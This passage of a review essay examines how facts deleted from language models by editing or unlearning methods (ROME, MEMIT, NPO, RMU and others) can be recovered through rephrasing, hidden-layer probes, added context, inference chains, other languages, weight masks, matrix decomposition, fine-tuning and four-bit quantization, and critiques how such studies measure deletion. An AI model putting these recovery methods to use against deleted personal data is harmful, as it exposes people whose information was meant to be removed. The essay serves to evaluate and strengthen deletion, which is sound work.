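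After Error Injection, the middle layers still reveal the old answer for nearly every fact, even though the false answer is the most probable output. Patil and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps an edit toward a false country makes countries in general more probable in those layers, including the right one. But this is at best part of the explanation, because top-word recovery after Error Injection was only 20.7% with ROME on zsRE.

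### Defences that fail on a different test

Head Projection works well against the top-word test, which it was designed to defeat, but the layer-change test still recovers 20.3% of the answers. Max-Entropy resists both of these tests, which read the model's middle layers. However, the rephrasing test, which only requires asking the model questions, still recovers 27.9% of the answers (164 of 587), far more than either of the other two. An evaluation of Max-Entropy without the rephrasing test would have made deletion look almost solved.

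The test that recovers the most answers also varies between models. With ROME and Max-Entropy on Llama-2-7B, the rewrite score was 99.3% and top-word recovery was 3.1%, but the rephrasing test recovered 52.9% of the answers. On GPT-2 XL, the rephrasing test recovered 4.7% and the layer-change test recovered 41.4%. An evaluator who ran only the rephrasing test would have concluded that the edit removed nearly all the answers from GPT-2 XL but fewer than half from Llama-2-7B.

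The rephrasing defence trains the edit on rewordings, but it raised rephrasing recovery to 29.3%, from 22.8% with plain Fact Erasure, and more than doubled top-word recovery. The defence worked only when the test used exactly the rewordings from the edit, so the model had apparently learned those sentences instead of losing the fact. Stronger edits lowered rephrasing recovery, but they also reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

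ROME scores 99.1% on the standard paraphrase test for injected facts, so a 28% recovery rate for deleted answers is surprising. Part of the difference arises because recovery counts as successful if any of 20 sampled answers contains the old one. If every sampled answer had the same chance of containing it, a chance of only 1.6% would produce 28% recovery. The chance probably varies between facts, with a minority easy to recover and most very hard to recover. At a constant 1.6%, 40 answers would recover 48%, but the measured rates rose little after 20.

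### How much of the recovery could be luck

As with repeated sampling, some of the recovered answers could be lucky guesses. There are about 200 countries, so 20 picked at random would include the right one about 10% of the time, and 20 well-known ones would include it much more often. For a question about somebody's native language, 20 common languages would include the right answer for most people. Lucky guesses are also more likely because the experiment selects facts that the model answered correctly, and the model may have guessed some of those answers from the name.

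Patil and colleagues do not report how often the tests would succeed by chance, in either the main text or the appendix. When limited to one candidate answer, the layer-change test still found the old answer 18% of the time after an Empty Response edit. Luck is a less likely explanation for success with one guess than with 20, although always guessing the most common answer for each type of question would also succeed sometimes.

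A simple control would be to look for a wrong answer of the same kind. After deleting Spain, the evaluator would check how often the 20 candidates include Italy, the answer for some other university. If Italy appeared as often as Spain, the candidates would reflect only that the question calls for a country, not information the model stores about this university. The low recovery rate under Max-Entropy cannot serve as the chance rate, because an edit that flattens the middle layers would remove lucky guesses along with stored answers.

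The appendix shows, apparently by accident, how much the tests recover when nothing has been deleted. An edit that combined Max-Entropy with constrained fine-tuning had no effect, with a rewrite score of 0.00 and no change in accuracy on other facts. On this practically unedited model, the top-word test recovered 99.3% of the answers and the rephrasing test 75.8%. The rephrasing test therefore misses about a quarter of the facts even when none have been deleted, so failing to recover an answer is weak evidence that the fact has gone. The 28% it recovered after a Max-Entropy edit is more than a third of what it recovered here, but without a chance rate we can't tell how much of that 28% reflects stored facts.

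### Old answers that return with added context

Other researchers put text before the unchanged edit prompt. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. In their example, an edit changes the President of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes the plain prompt with Trump, but answers Biden if the prompt follows the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

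They tested three kinds of added text: a summary of up to three sentences from the Wikipedia article on the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a yes-or-no question that contains the whole original fact. Let a be the added text, q the edit prompt, o the old answer and o\* the new one. The two metrics are

$$\text{OM} = \text{share of prompts where the model outputs } o \qquad \text{OP} = \text{share where } p'(o \mid a, q) > p'(o^{*} \mid a, q)$$

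OP is the reverse of pairwise success, measured with the extra text in place. For CounterFact edits, the table gives efficacy on the plain prompt and OM for each kind of text, both in percent. Where efficacy differed between the three sets of prompts, it gives the range.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | OM: summary | OM: repetition | OM: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
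| | ROME | 100 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 98.5–100 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| | ROME | 98.5–100 | 56.0 | 52.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99.3–100 | 72.6 | 68.0 | 55.4 |
| | ROME | 99.5–100 | 59.5 | 48.7 | 68.5 |

On Llama-3, AlphaEdit has perfect efficacy, but the old answer returns for 72.5% of the prompts that follow a Wikipedia summary. Xie and colleagues had edited facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and kept only the prompts that brought back the old answer after at least one of those edits, so the figure is not the share of all AlphaEdit edits that are superficial. The selection left 1,011 prompts from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE. Suppose they had started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 50 that failed. A new method that failed on 36 of those would have a failure rate of 72%, but its rate over the full 1,000 might be as low as 3.6%. Since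 AlphaEdit was not used to select the prompts, its result does show that prompts that bring back the old answer after one method's edits often do so after another's.

A second difficulty is that the added text names or describes the old answer. If a passage about Spain comes before the Madrid prompt and the model completes it with "Spain", the model may have retrieved the original fact or copied a word from the passage. Copying is a real possibility because the unedited GPT-J also did worse on neighbourhood prompts when a statement with another answer came first. An evaluator could tell the two apart by using a passage about Norway instead. If the edited model then answered "Norway" about as often as it had answered "Spain", the original fact would explain little of the result.

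Xie and colleagues report no such control, but they trace the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word position to another. When they switched these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama-3, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%. They interpret this as evidence that the heads contain the original knowledge. But a model would also use attention heads to copy a word from its prompt, so the result fits both explanations.

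Even if the original fact returns, the test has limited relevance to a person who wants information kept from strangers, because anyone who can put the old answer in the prompt already has it. They could at most confirm it, which may still matter if they have a short list of suspects or addresses.

### Facts that the model can work out

A model may also arrive at a deleted answer by reasoning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* illustrates this with two characters from the Harry Potter novels. Suppose an edit deletes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model may still have two other facts:

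1. Arthur Weasley is the father of Ron.
2. Arthur Weasley is the father of Ginny.

The model's other answers still imply that Ron and Ginny have the same father. The edit may have perfect efficacy, since the model no longer names Ginny when asked for Ron's sister, but anyone can recover the fact in two steps by asking about the father.

The researchers treat such a chain as only as strong as its weakest link. If u(t) is the model's confidence in a supporting fact t, the confidence of a chain P is

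$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t)$$

A target meets their standard of "deep unlearning" if the model's confidence in the target and in every supporting chain is below a chosen threshold. Deleting one fact breaks a chain, so their method searches for a small set of facts whose deletion would break every chain it has found, and prefers facts in which the model has less confidence.

They tested it on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using the 100 relations that had the most supporting chains in the novels. For each of five unlearning methods, they compared three lists of facts to forget: the 100 targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact, and the targets plus the smaller set of facts that breaks the chains. A chain scores 1 if the model gets any fact in it wrong after unlearning. Otherwise, its score is the fraction by which the chain's confidence fell.

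With NPO and continued training on facts to keep, Gemma scored 0.39 when it was trained to forget only the targets. Forgetting every supporting fact raised the score to 0.999, but the model then gave the same answer as before on only 20% of nearby facts. Forgetting the smaller set gave a score of 0.58 and preserved 84% of those answers. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against the unwanted answers, broke every chain when applied to the full list, but the model then gave none of its earlier answers on nearby facts and solved no reasoning problems.

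These scores measure whether the premises survive, not whether the model draws the conclusion. A model might know who Arthur's children are and still fail to say that they are siblings, or reach the conclusion by a route that the researchers didn't find. The scores also show that the methods affect facts that were not targeted. On Qwen, forgetting only the targets produced scores between 0.56 and 0.84 for the supporting facts. With a lighter form of training that adds small matrices to the original weights, the scores were between −0.64 and 0.11. A negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts. Editing methods such as ROME, which change one matrix for one subject, may well leave supporting facts in place too, but the experiment did not include them.

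In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test instead whether a model can still use a deleted fact to reach a different answer. In one example, the deleted fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and they ask the model on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. They wrote questions with six logical structures and tested six unlearning methods on three models. Their score is the percentage of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, so 100 means the model now gets everything wrong and a negative score means its accuracy improved. The table shows three methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

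| Method | Direct question | Two-step chain | Elimination of alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

Gradient ascent and NPO look equally good on direct questions, but questions that require reasoning backwards show that NPO leaves much more knowledge behind. Indirect questions don't always expose more than direct ones, though. Models kept more of their original accuracy on two-step chains than on direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations of method and model, and less in eight.

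A correct indirect answer is also weaker evidence than a correct direct one. A model could guess the right continent because there are only a few, and the name Louis Joseph suggests France even to someone who has never heard of him. If an edited model says students at the Autonomous University of Madrid pay in euros, that answer narrows down the country without identifying it.

Whether a deduction counts as a failed deletion depends on the standard of removal. It doesn't count under the never-learned standard, because a model never trained on the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings could still infer it from who their father is. If the aim was that nobody could recover the fact, the deletion has failed, whether the model recalled the answer or inferred it. No edit confined to one triple could meet that aim here, and the results on Gemma show how much other knowledge may be lost in meeting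 it.

When a model still gives a deleted answer, an evaluator can get some idea of whether it inferred that answer from related facts by deleting one of those facts as well. If the model no longer recalls who Ginny's father is but still names her as Ron's sister, it did not need to infer the relationship from their shared father.

### The same question in another language

A person can also ask the same question in another language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, made CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B in English and measured pairwise success in five languages. With AlphaEdit, the success rate was 97.0% in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. These edits insert new facts, and choosing at random between the old and new answers would score about 50%, so the edits may have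 had almost no effect in Urdu.

The formula for ROME's update helps explain the decline. Like a different name for the subject, a translation of the prompt produces a different key, k₂. The share of the change that reaches it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_2}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}$$

If k₂ equals k\*, then α is 1 and the edit applies in full. Verma and colleagues found that α for German peaked at about 0.4, in one of the earlier layers. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer, so less than 8% of the edit applied. Even that part may point in the wrong direction, because producing the right word in Hindi requires a different change than in English. Similarly, *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that edits in Chinese and English act independently and can be added together without interfering.

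If deletions behave the same way, removing Spain from the English prompt would leave much of the Hindi answer intact. The direct evidence comes from unlearning and is mixed. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used four methods to make a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget two invented authors from TOFU, then translated the 40 questions about them into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks.

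| Language | Answers that leaked |
|---|---|
| German | 10% |
| Spanish | 5% |
| French | 2.5% to 5%, depending on the method |
| Chinese | 2.5% |
| Arabic, Hindi, Japanese | 0% |

The measure may account for much of the low rate. An answer counted as a leak if its word overlap with the correct answer exceeded 0.3, and the researchers had not checked that threshold against human judgement. If they compared answers in Arabic or Japanese script with a correct answer in English, even a perfect reply would share almost no words with it. In German, the measure may instead have counted too many leaks. All four methods leaked on exactly 10% of the questions, which would be a surprising coincidence if the leaks depended on what each method had removed. Some of those answers may have passed the threshold because they repeated the author's long name from the question.

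The results also include no Arabic leak rate for the model before unlearning, and it may never have been able to answer in Arabic because it learned about the authors from English text. In English, where it clearly could answer, the same four models leaked in 73% to 84% of answers to prompts designed to get around the unlearning, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. A judge model scored those answers, and a person who reviewed ten of its decisions found three wrong, including two that counted false answers as leaks.

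Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, avoid several of these problems. They trained models on invented facts in one language, made them forget the facts in that language, and tested 174 combinations of language and script. For each one they compared the probability of the correct answer in three models: the one that had learned the facts (p_L), the one that had unlearned them (p_U), and a reference model that had never seen them (p_R). The share of access removed is

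$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{p_U - p_R}{p_L - p_R}$$

A value of 100% means the unlearned model gives the correct answer no more probability than the reference model does. Higher values mean it gives the answer even less probability. The table shows percentages for questions and answers in the same language.

| Method | Removal in the language of unlearning | Average removal in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
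|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

By this measure, RMU completely removed the facts in the language used for unlearning, but it left three quarters of the access in the worst of the other languages. GradDiff did best, partly because it pushed many answers below their level in a model that had never seen them.

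Skow and colleagues also offer a likely reason for the low leak rate that Gupta and colleagues found. After training in one language, their Llama models could give the correct answer with reasonable probability in only 29.6% of the other languages. If a fact never became accessible in a language, a model's later failure to produce it in that language is not evidence that unlearning removed it.

The researchers computed these probabilities by teacher forcing, but they also tested written answers. In these tests, they unlearned facts in three languages and asked for answers in those three and three others. Between 25% and 32% of the answers revealed the full fact, and about half revealed at least part of it.

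Other studies also find that unlearning transfers unevenly between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) finds that the effects mostly stay within one language, with some transfer between similar ones such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that transfer is asymmetric, so unlearning in language A may affect language B more than unlearning in B affects A. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), many facts seemed almost inaccessible when only exact answers counted, but measuring similarity in meaning still revealed clear traces of them.

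Asking a question in a different script, but the same language, can be enough to recover a deleted answer. In one example from Skow and colleagues, a model unlearned an invented author's genre from a Hindi question written in Roman letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for that question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the usual Hindi script. Unlearning each fact in every language would close many of these gaps, but in their experiments it also did more damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep.

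## Evidence from inside the model and from later changes to its weights

The recovery tests so far leave the edited weights unchanged, but someone who has the weights can also change them and ask the original question again. If the old answer comes back after a change that contains no information about it, the edited model must still have held it in some form. Researchers make such changes to undo edits, but ordinary maintenance can also bring an answer back by accident.

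### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, asked whether ROME and MEMIT overwrite a fact or only suppress it. Their tool is a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix. If Ŵᵢ is the matrix after edit i, the masked matrix is

$$\hat{W}_i \odot K \qquad \text{with every entry of } K \text{ equal to 0 or 1}$$

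where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. A zero switches a weight off and a one leaves it as it was.

They trained one mask on many edits to make each old answer more probable than the new one, switch off no more than about 10% of the weights, and keep the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model. For ROME, they trained on 3,000 single CounterFact edits and tested on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits simultaneously, trained the mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 different edits.

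The main score is the share of facts for which the old answer is more probable than the new one, the reverse of the pairwise success test. Top-1 agreement is the share of facts for which the model's most probable next token matches the unedited model's. The table gives percentages, and the "after" columns are for edits the mask was not trained on.

| Method | Model | Weights switched off | Old answer beats new: before | after | Top-1 agreement: before | after |
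|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 0.2 | 82 | 1.0 | 77 |
| | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 0.0 | 79 | 0.5 | 72 |
| | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 1.7 | 68 | 3.1 | 66 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 7.2 | 74 | 14.4 | 78 |
| | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 0.2 | 78 | 0.6 | 65 |
| | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 0.0 | 70 | 0.3 | 60 |

Nearly all the edits had worked by the usual measure. The same mask then reversed most of them, although it contained no information about the subjects in the test set.

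In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights that the mask switches off are ones that ROME had changed a lot. Switching off the weights with the largest changes also reverses over 90% of edits, but only when 30% of the matrix is removed.

### How attention might suppress the old fact

Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each layer adds to an answer's logit. They propose that an edit works in three steps:

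1. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal for the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raises that layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, or 35 times.
2. Attention heads in later layers pick up this signal and strengthen it further. In Llama-3.2, most of the increase appears here, in layers 19 to 21.
3. The later feed-forward layers go on processing the old fact much as before, but the new answer now outweighs it.

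With the mask in place, the extra attention largely disappears and the later feed-forward layers change little. This fits Xie and colleagues' evidence that a few attention heads help bring old answers back. However, the mask weakens the signal at the edited feed-forward layer, before it reaches the attention heads. This would reduce the later attention even if attention merely passed the edit along. A more direct test would change only the attention and leave the edited layer alone.

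In another experiment, the researchers kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, but more than a third of the edits still worked without them. Switching off any tenth of a layer's weights might also obstruct editing. A random mask of the same size would test this, but they don't report trying one.

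### From reversal to "never erased"

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT do not erase the original facts. The results support this for many facts, but the main score makes the case look stronger than it is.

The ROME training and test edits cover the same ten relations. The 1,700 test facts have only 204 different old answers, and the 3,000 training facts have 236. A mask over GPT-2 XL's edited matrix has about ten million entries, enough to learn which answers are common for these relations. The researchers therefore tested masking on 1,000 edits from ten other relations. Masking reversed 77% of these edits in GPT-2 XL, close to the original 82%, but only 59% in Llama-3.2, down from 79%. Learning the familiar relations may explain part of the Llama result but explains little of the GPT-2 XL result.

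The test also requires only that the old answer be more probable than one alternative. In an unedited GPT-2 XL, it already is in about 78% of CounterFact cases, including many facts the model cannot state. The mask's 82% is therefore close to what removing the edits completely would produce, but it doesn't mean that the model has learned 82% of the facts. A model that guessed Spain from the university's name would also pass.

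The reversal score for Llama-3.2 mostly compares two words that the model would almost never produce directly after the prompt, so it provides little evidence about the model's normal answers. The old answers had an average probability of about 0.000025 before editing, and the new answers averaged 0.0002 after ROME edits. Perhaps the researchers scored a form of each word that Llama rarely writes in that position.

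Top-1 agreement is stricter because the token has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, and 60% to 78% is still a high rate. But the restored token may not be the old answer. GPT-2 XL gave the old answers an average probability of only 0.045 before editing, so its top token must often have been something else, such as "the", and restoring that token also counts as agreement. A better test would use only facts for which the unedited model's top token is the old answer, and count how often the masked model's top token is that answer again.

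All of these edits injected a new fact. An Empty Response deletion similarly injects "dummy" as the new answer, so the attention account may well apply to it. Fact Erasure promotes no new answer, so there may be no strong signal for a mask to remove. It is an open question whether one mask could reverse that kind of deletion.

### Reversing edits without knowing the old answer

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reverse edits without any training, so their method cannot learn which old answers are common. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

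$$\hat{W} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T} \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$$

A ROME edit adds one such part. In GPT-2 XL, the addition is so large that the first part of the edited matrix points in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). Dropping the first k parts should therefore remove the edit and leave most of the original matrix.

The test used 310 ROME edits from 31 CounterFact relations. At the best value of k, the model's next token matched the unedited model's in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. The method removes the new answer more reliably than it restores the old one. With 14 parts dropped from its matrix, GPT-J produced the new token in 2% of cases, the original token in 80%, and neither in about 18%.

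In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reverse chosen edits while trying to keep the rest. Their method needs the edited model and the subjects and relations of the facts to restore, but not the old answers. They made 100 edits to a model and then reversed 50. With ROME on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact, agreement with the unedited model on those 50 facts rose from 21% to 96%, while the model gave the same next token as before the reversal for 74% of the other edits. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 50% and 57%.

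This matters for private information because an attacker often knows whose details they want. If the results carry over to deletions, the attacker might need only the person's name and the type of information to target the right edit.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues made the edited model begin its answer with the first token of the unedited model's answer. After ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, the edited model never produced this token on its own, but when the token was supplied, 54% of the following tokens matched the unedited model's text. As with "Charles" and "Darwin", the edit may have changed the start of an answer much more than the rest. Some of the agreement is to be expected, though, because the supplied token reveals part of the answer and any fluent model might continue it similarly.

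Reversal matters most when a developer releases the weights or someone steals them, because a person who uses a model through a website cannot apply a mask or drop parts of a matrix. Reversal does not measure how often an ordinary user would see the old answer. If a model outputs "Spain" once in a thousand replies, ordinary users will see it at that rate, even if someone with the weights could raise the rate to 80%. The hidden-state recovery that Patil and colleagues report has the same limit, since a word that is probable in a middle layer may never reach the output.

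### Facts that return after further edits

The same weights can also change after a deletion for reasons unrelated to the deleted fact. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) deleted facts about the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin, in that order, from small models. The deletion method, AI Engram, removes the part of the weights that it associates with a concept. After each deletion, Schessl measured how well the model could still complete the Eiffel Tower fact.

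The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct answer's average probability per token. In Qwen2-0.5B, the loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after that fact was deleted, then fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum fact was deleted and to 4.85 after the insulin fact was deleted. The answer's probability went from 95% to 0.013%, then rose to 0.5% and 0.8%. The rise after the first deletion was 58-fold, but the erasure score would have fallen only from 0.9999 to about 0.992, which an evaluator who looked only at the average efficacy might not notice.

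In Qwen3-0.6B, deleting the insulin fact lowered the Eiffel Tower loss from 13.20 to 9.88. Picking a token at random from its vocabulary of about 150,000 gives a loss of 11.9, so the answer went from less likely than a random pick to somewhat more likely. The model may have been drifting back towards an ordinary guess rather than recovering the fact. The third model, TinyLlama, had barely learned the fact and showed little change.

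The experiment covers only six concepts, one main sequence of deletions and models of at most 1.1 billion parameters. It shows that a deleted answer can become more probable without anyone targeting it, but not how often this happens with ROME or MEMIT in larger models.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

Developers often train a model further for a particular task. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared efficacy before and after such training across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of training. They fine-tuned the models on reasoning questions unrelated to the edits, either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, a lighter method that trains small added matrices. The table shows some of their zsRE results in percent.

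| Model | Editing method | Edits | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 10,000 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning can make edits fail even if it doesn't change the edited layers. In one test with 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, efficacy on CounterFact fell from 96% to 72% after only the other layers were fine-tuned.

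The researchers also report that up to 25.27% of successful edits became unsuccessful. This figure comes from 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, and it is hard to reconcile with the efficacy scores, which fell from 89.8% to 50.0% in the same setting. If each edit simply passes or fails, that drop means at least 44% of the successful edits became unsuccessful. The efficacy scores are probably more reliable.

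These scores measure whether the model loses the new answer, not whether it returns to the old one. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, an edit changed the origin of the television series *Savdhaan India* from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model said India again. In another, an edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London.

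Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that the second outcome was more common after ROME edits. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and fine-tuned each edited model on ordinary web text. To avoid teaching the answers again, they removed passages that contained important words from the prompts or the true answers. The new answers soon faded, but related words usually replaced them, and the original answers stayed improbable.

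In their example, the unedited model completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with Microsoft at a probability of 0.258. After an edit, it gave Apple a probability of 0.992. After fine-tuning on two passes through the web text, the leading answers were Intel (0.247), Nokia (0.147) and Google (0.08). Removing passages that mention Microsoft may have made that word less likely in general, but this probably doesn't explain the whole result. The researchers filtered the text in the same way for 100 unedited facts, and the model still gave the right answer for about 80% of them, as it had before fine-tuning.

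If the original answer doesn't return after fine-tuning, that is only weak evidence that the edit removed it. Wen and Zhang take this result as evidence that ROME erases the old knowledge, but reversal experiments on the same model suggest otherwise, since switching off selected weights often restores the old preference. Ordinary training may weaken the edit but also change much else in the model, so it need not bring the original answer back.

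Research on unlearning provides evidence that fine-tuning can bring back the exact answer. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a seven-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten invented authors from TOFU. They then tried to recover the authors' full names by training the model on two kinds of harmless questions. One set asked about other details of the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same format as the deleted questions.

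Training on questions about different authors recovered more names than training on questions about the same authors, for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it restored names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors restored none even though they contained the missing names. With SCRUB, another unlearning method, training on questions about different authors restored the forgotten names completely.

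Recovering these names is strong evidence of suppression. The score required the exact full name, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and the training questions that recovered it did not contain it. A model is far less likely to guess a full name by luck than a country or a language. Rewording the deleted questions in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover, so the original unlearning had probably blocked one form of question more than the information itself.

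Training a model on the deleted answers themselves is a weaker test, because it teaches the model those answers again. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models recover quickly under such training after several common unlearning methods.

### Rounding the weights

Even a change that involves no training can restore deleted text. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory, and many developers use it before release. A simple version with N bits rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step Δ:

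$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right) \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With four bits the rounding step is 25, and with eight bits it is about 1.6. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 9, both values round to 0 with four bits, so the change disappears. With eight bits they round to about 3.1 and 9.4, and most of it survives. Most small changes disappear in four-bit rounding, but one can survive if the weight is close to a rounding boundary.

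*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the MUSE benchmark. Averaged over the methods that also try to protect other abilities, unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. The table shows results for the Harry Potter novels, measured by how much the model's continuation overlaps with the real text. The KL constraint keeps the model's outputs on other text close to those of the original model.

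| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with KL constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

At full precision, the first two unlearned models look much like the retrained one, but after four-bit rounding they are much closer to the original. The retrained model hardly changes, so rounding did not create the knowledge. The model unlearned by gradient ascent with no protection for other abilities still scores zero after rounding, but it also can no longer answer questions about the material it was supposed to keep.

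Newer methods can avoid this kind of recovery. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a text overlap of 0.87 on the novels after four-bit rounding, almost the same as before. On questions about the BBC articles, the unlearned model's score rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 35.4. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at four or eight bits. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduces the recovery on those questions from 49.8 to 36.9 with one common four-bit technique, but it also lowers the score on knowledge the model should keep, from 45.1 to 36.8.

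Larger weight changes in fewer places are more likely to survive rounding. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that concentrating the changes in selected layers moves more weights across a rounding boundary. ROME puts its whole edit into one matrix, so its edits may survive four-bit rounding better than unlearning that spreads tiny changes through the model. This is only a prediction, because these quantization experiments tested the unlearning of collections of text, not edits to single facts.

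### When to measure efficacy

Measuring efficacy after the last edit is not enough if the weights later change in other ways. If a company tests a deletion at 16-bit precision and then fine-tunes the model or releases a 4-bit version, it has not tested the model people will use.

A company that hosts its model controls these changes and can repeat the test after each one. Once it publishes the weights, other people can fine-tune or compress them without telling anyone, but the company can at least try the likely changes before release. Rounding the weights is the easiest change to test because it needs no further training. A short round of fine-tuning should include questions in the same format as the one whose answer was deleted, since training on web text alone might not bring back a fact that those questions would.

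## Comparisons with models that never learned the fact

A model that never learned a fact can sometimes guess it. In the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, even the retrained model gave the right number for a Polish bus route it had never read about. Zero is therefore the wrong target for a deletion score when a model could have guessed the answer. Most of the scores so far use that target, so a deletion looks better the less often the model gives the old answer. A deletion score needs a control, and the best one is a reference model trained in the same way on everything except the fact, because its score shows how often a model gives the answer without having learned it.

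### The score that true absence earns

Suppose a model has learned from a leaked staff list that an employee works in the legal department. The company has five departments of equal size, so a reference model trained without the list gives each a probability of 0.20. The original model gives "legal" 0.90. Three edits are meant to delete the fact. The last column uses the formula from Skow and colleagues, which measures how much of the gap between the original and reference probabilities an edit has closed.

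| | Probability of "legal" | Each other department | Erasure score | Removal relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0 | 0% |
| Edit D | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Edit E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 100% |
| Edit F | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 129% |

The erasure score ranks Edit F first, but Edit F reveals the fact, because anyone who can see the probabilities, or who asks often enough, will notice the one department that the model never names. Edit E leaves no such clue. Edits to groups of facts can be noticed in the same way. The reference model would name the correct department for about 20 of 100 employees, and the chance of it getting none right is about one in five billion, so a score of zero would be strong evidence that somebody had tampered with the model.

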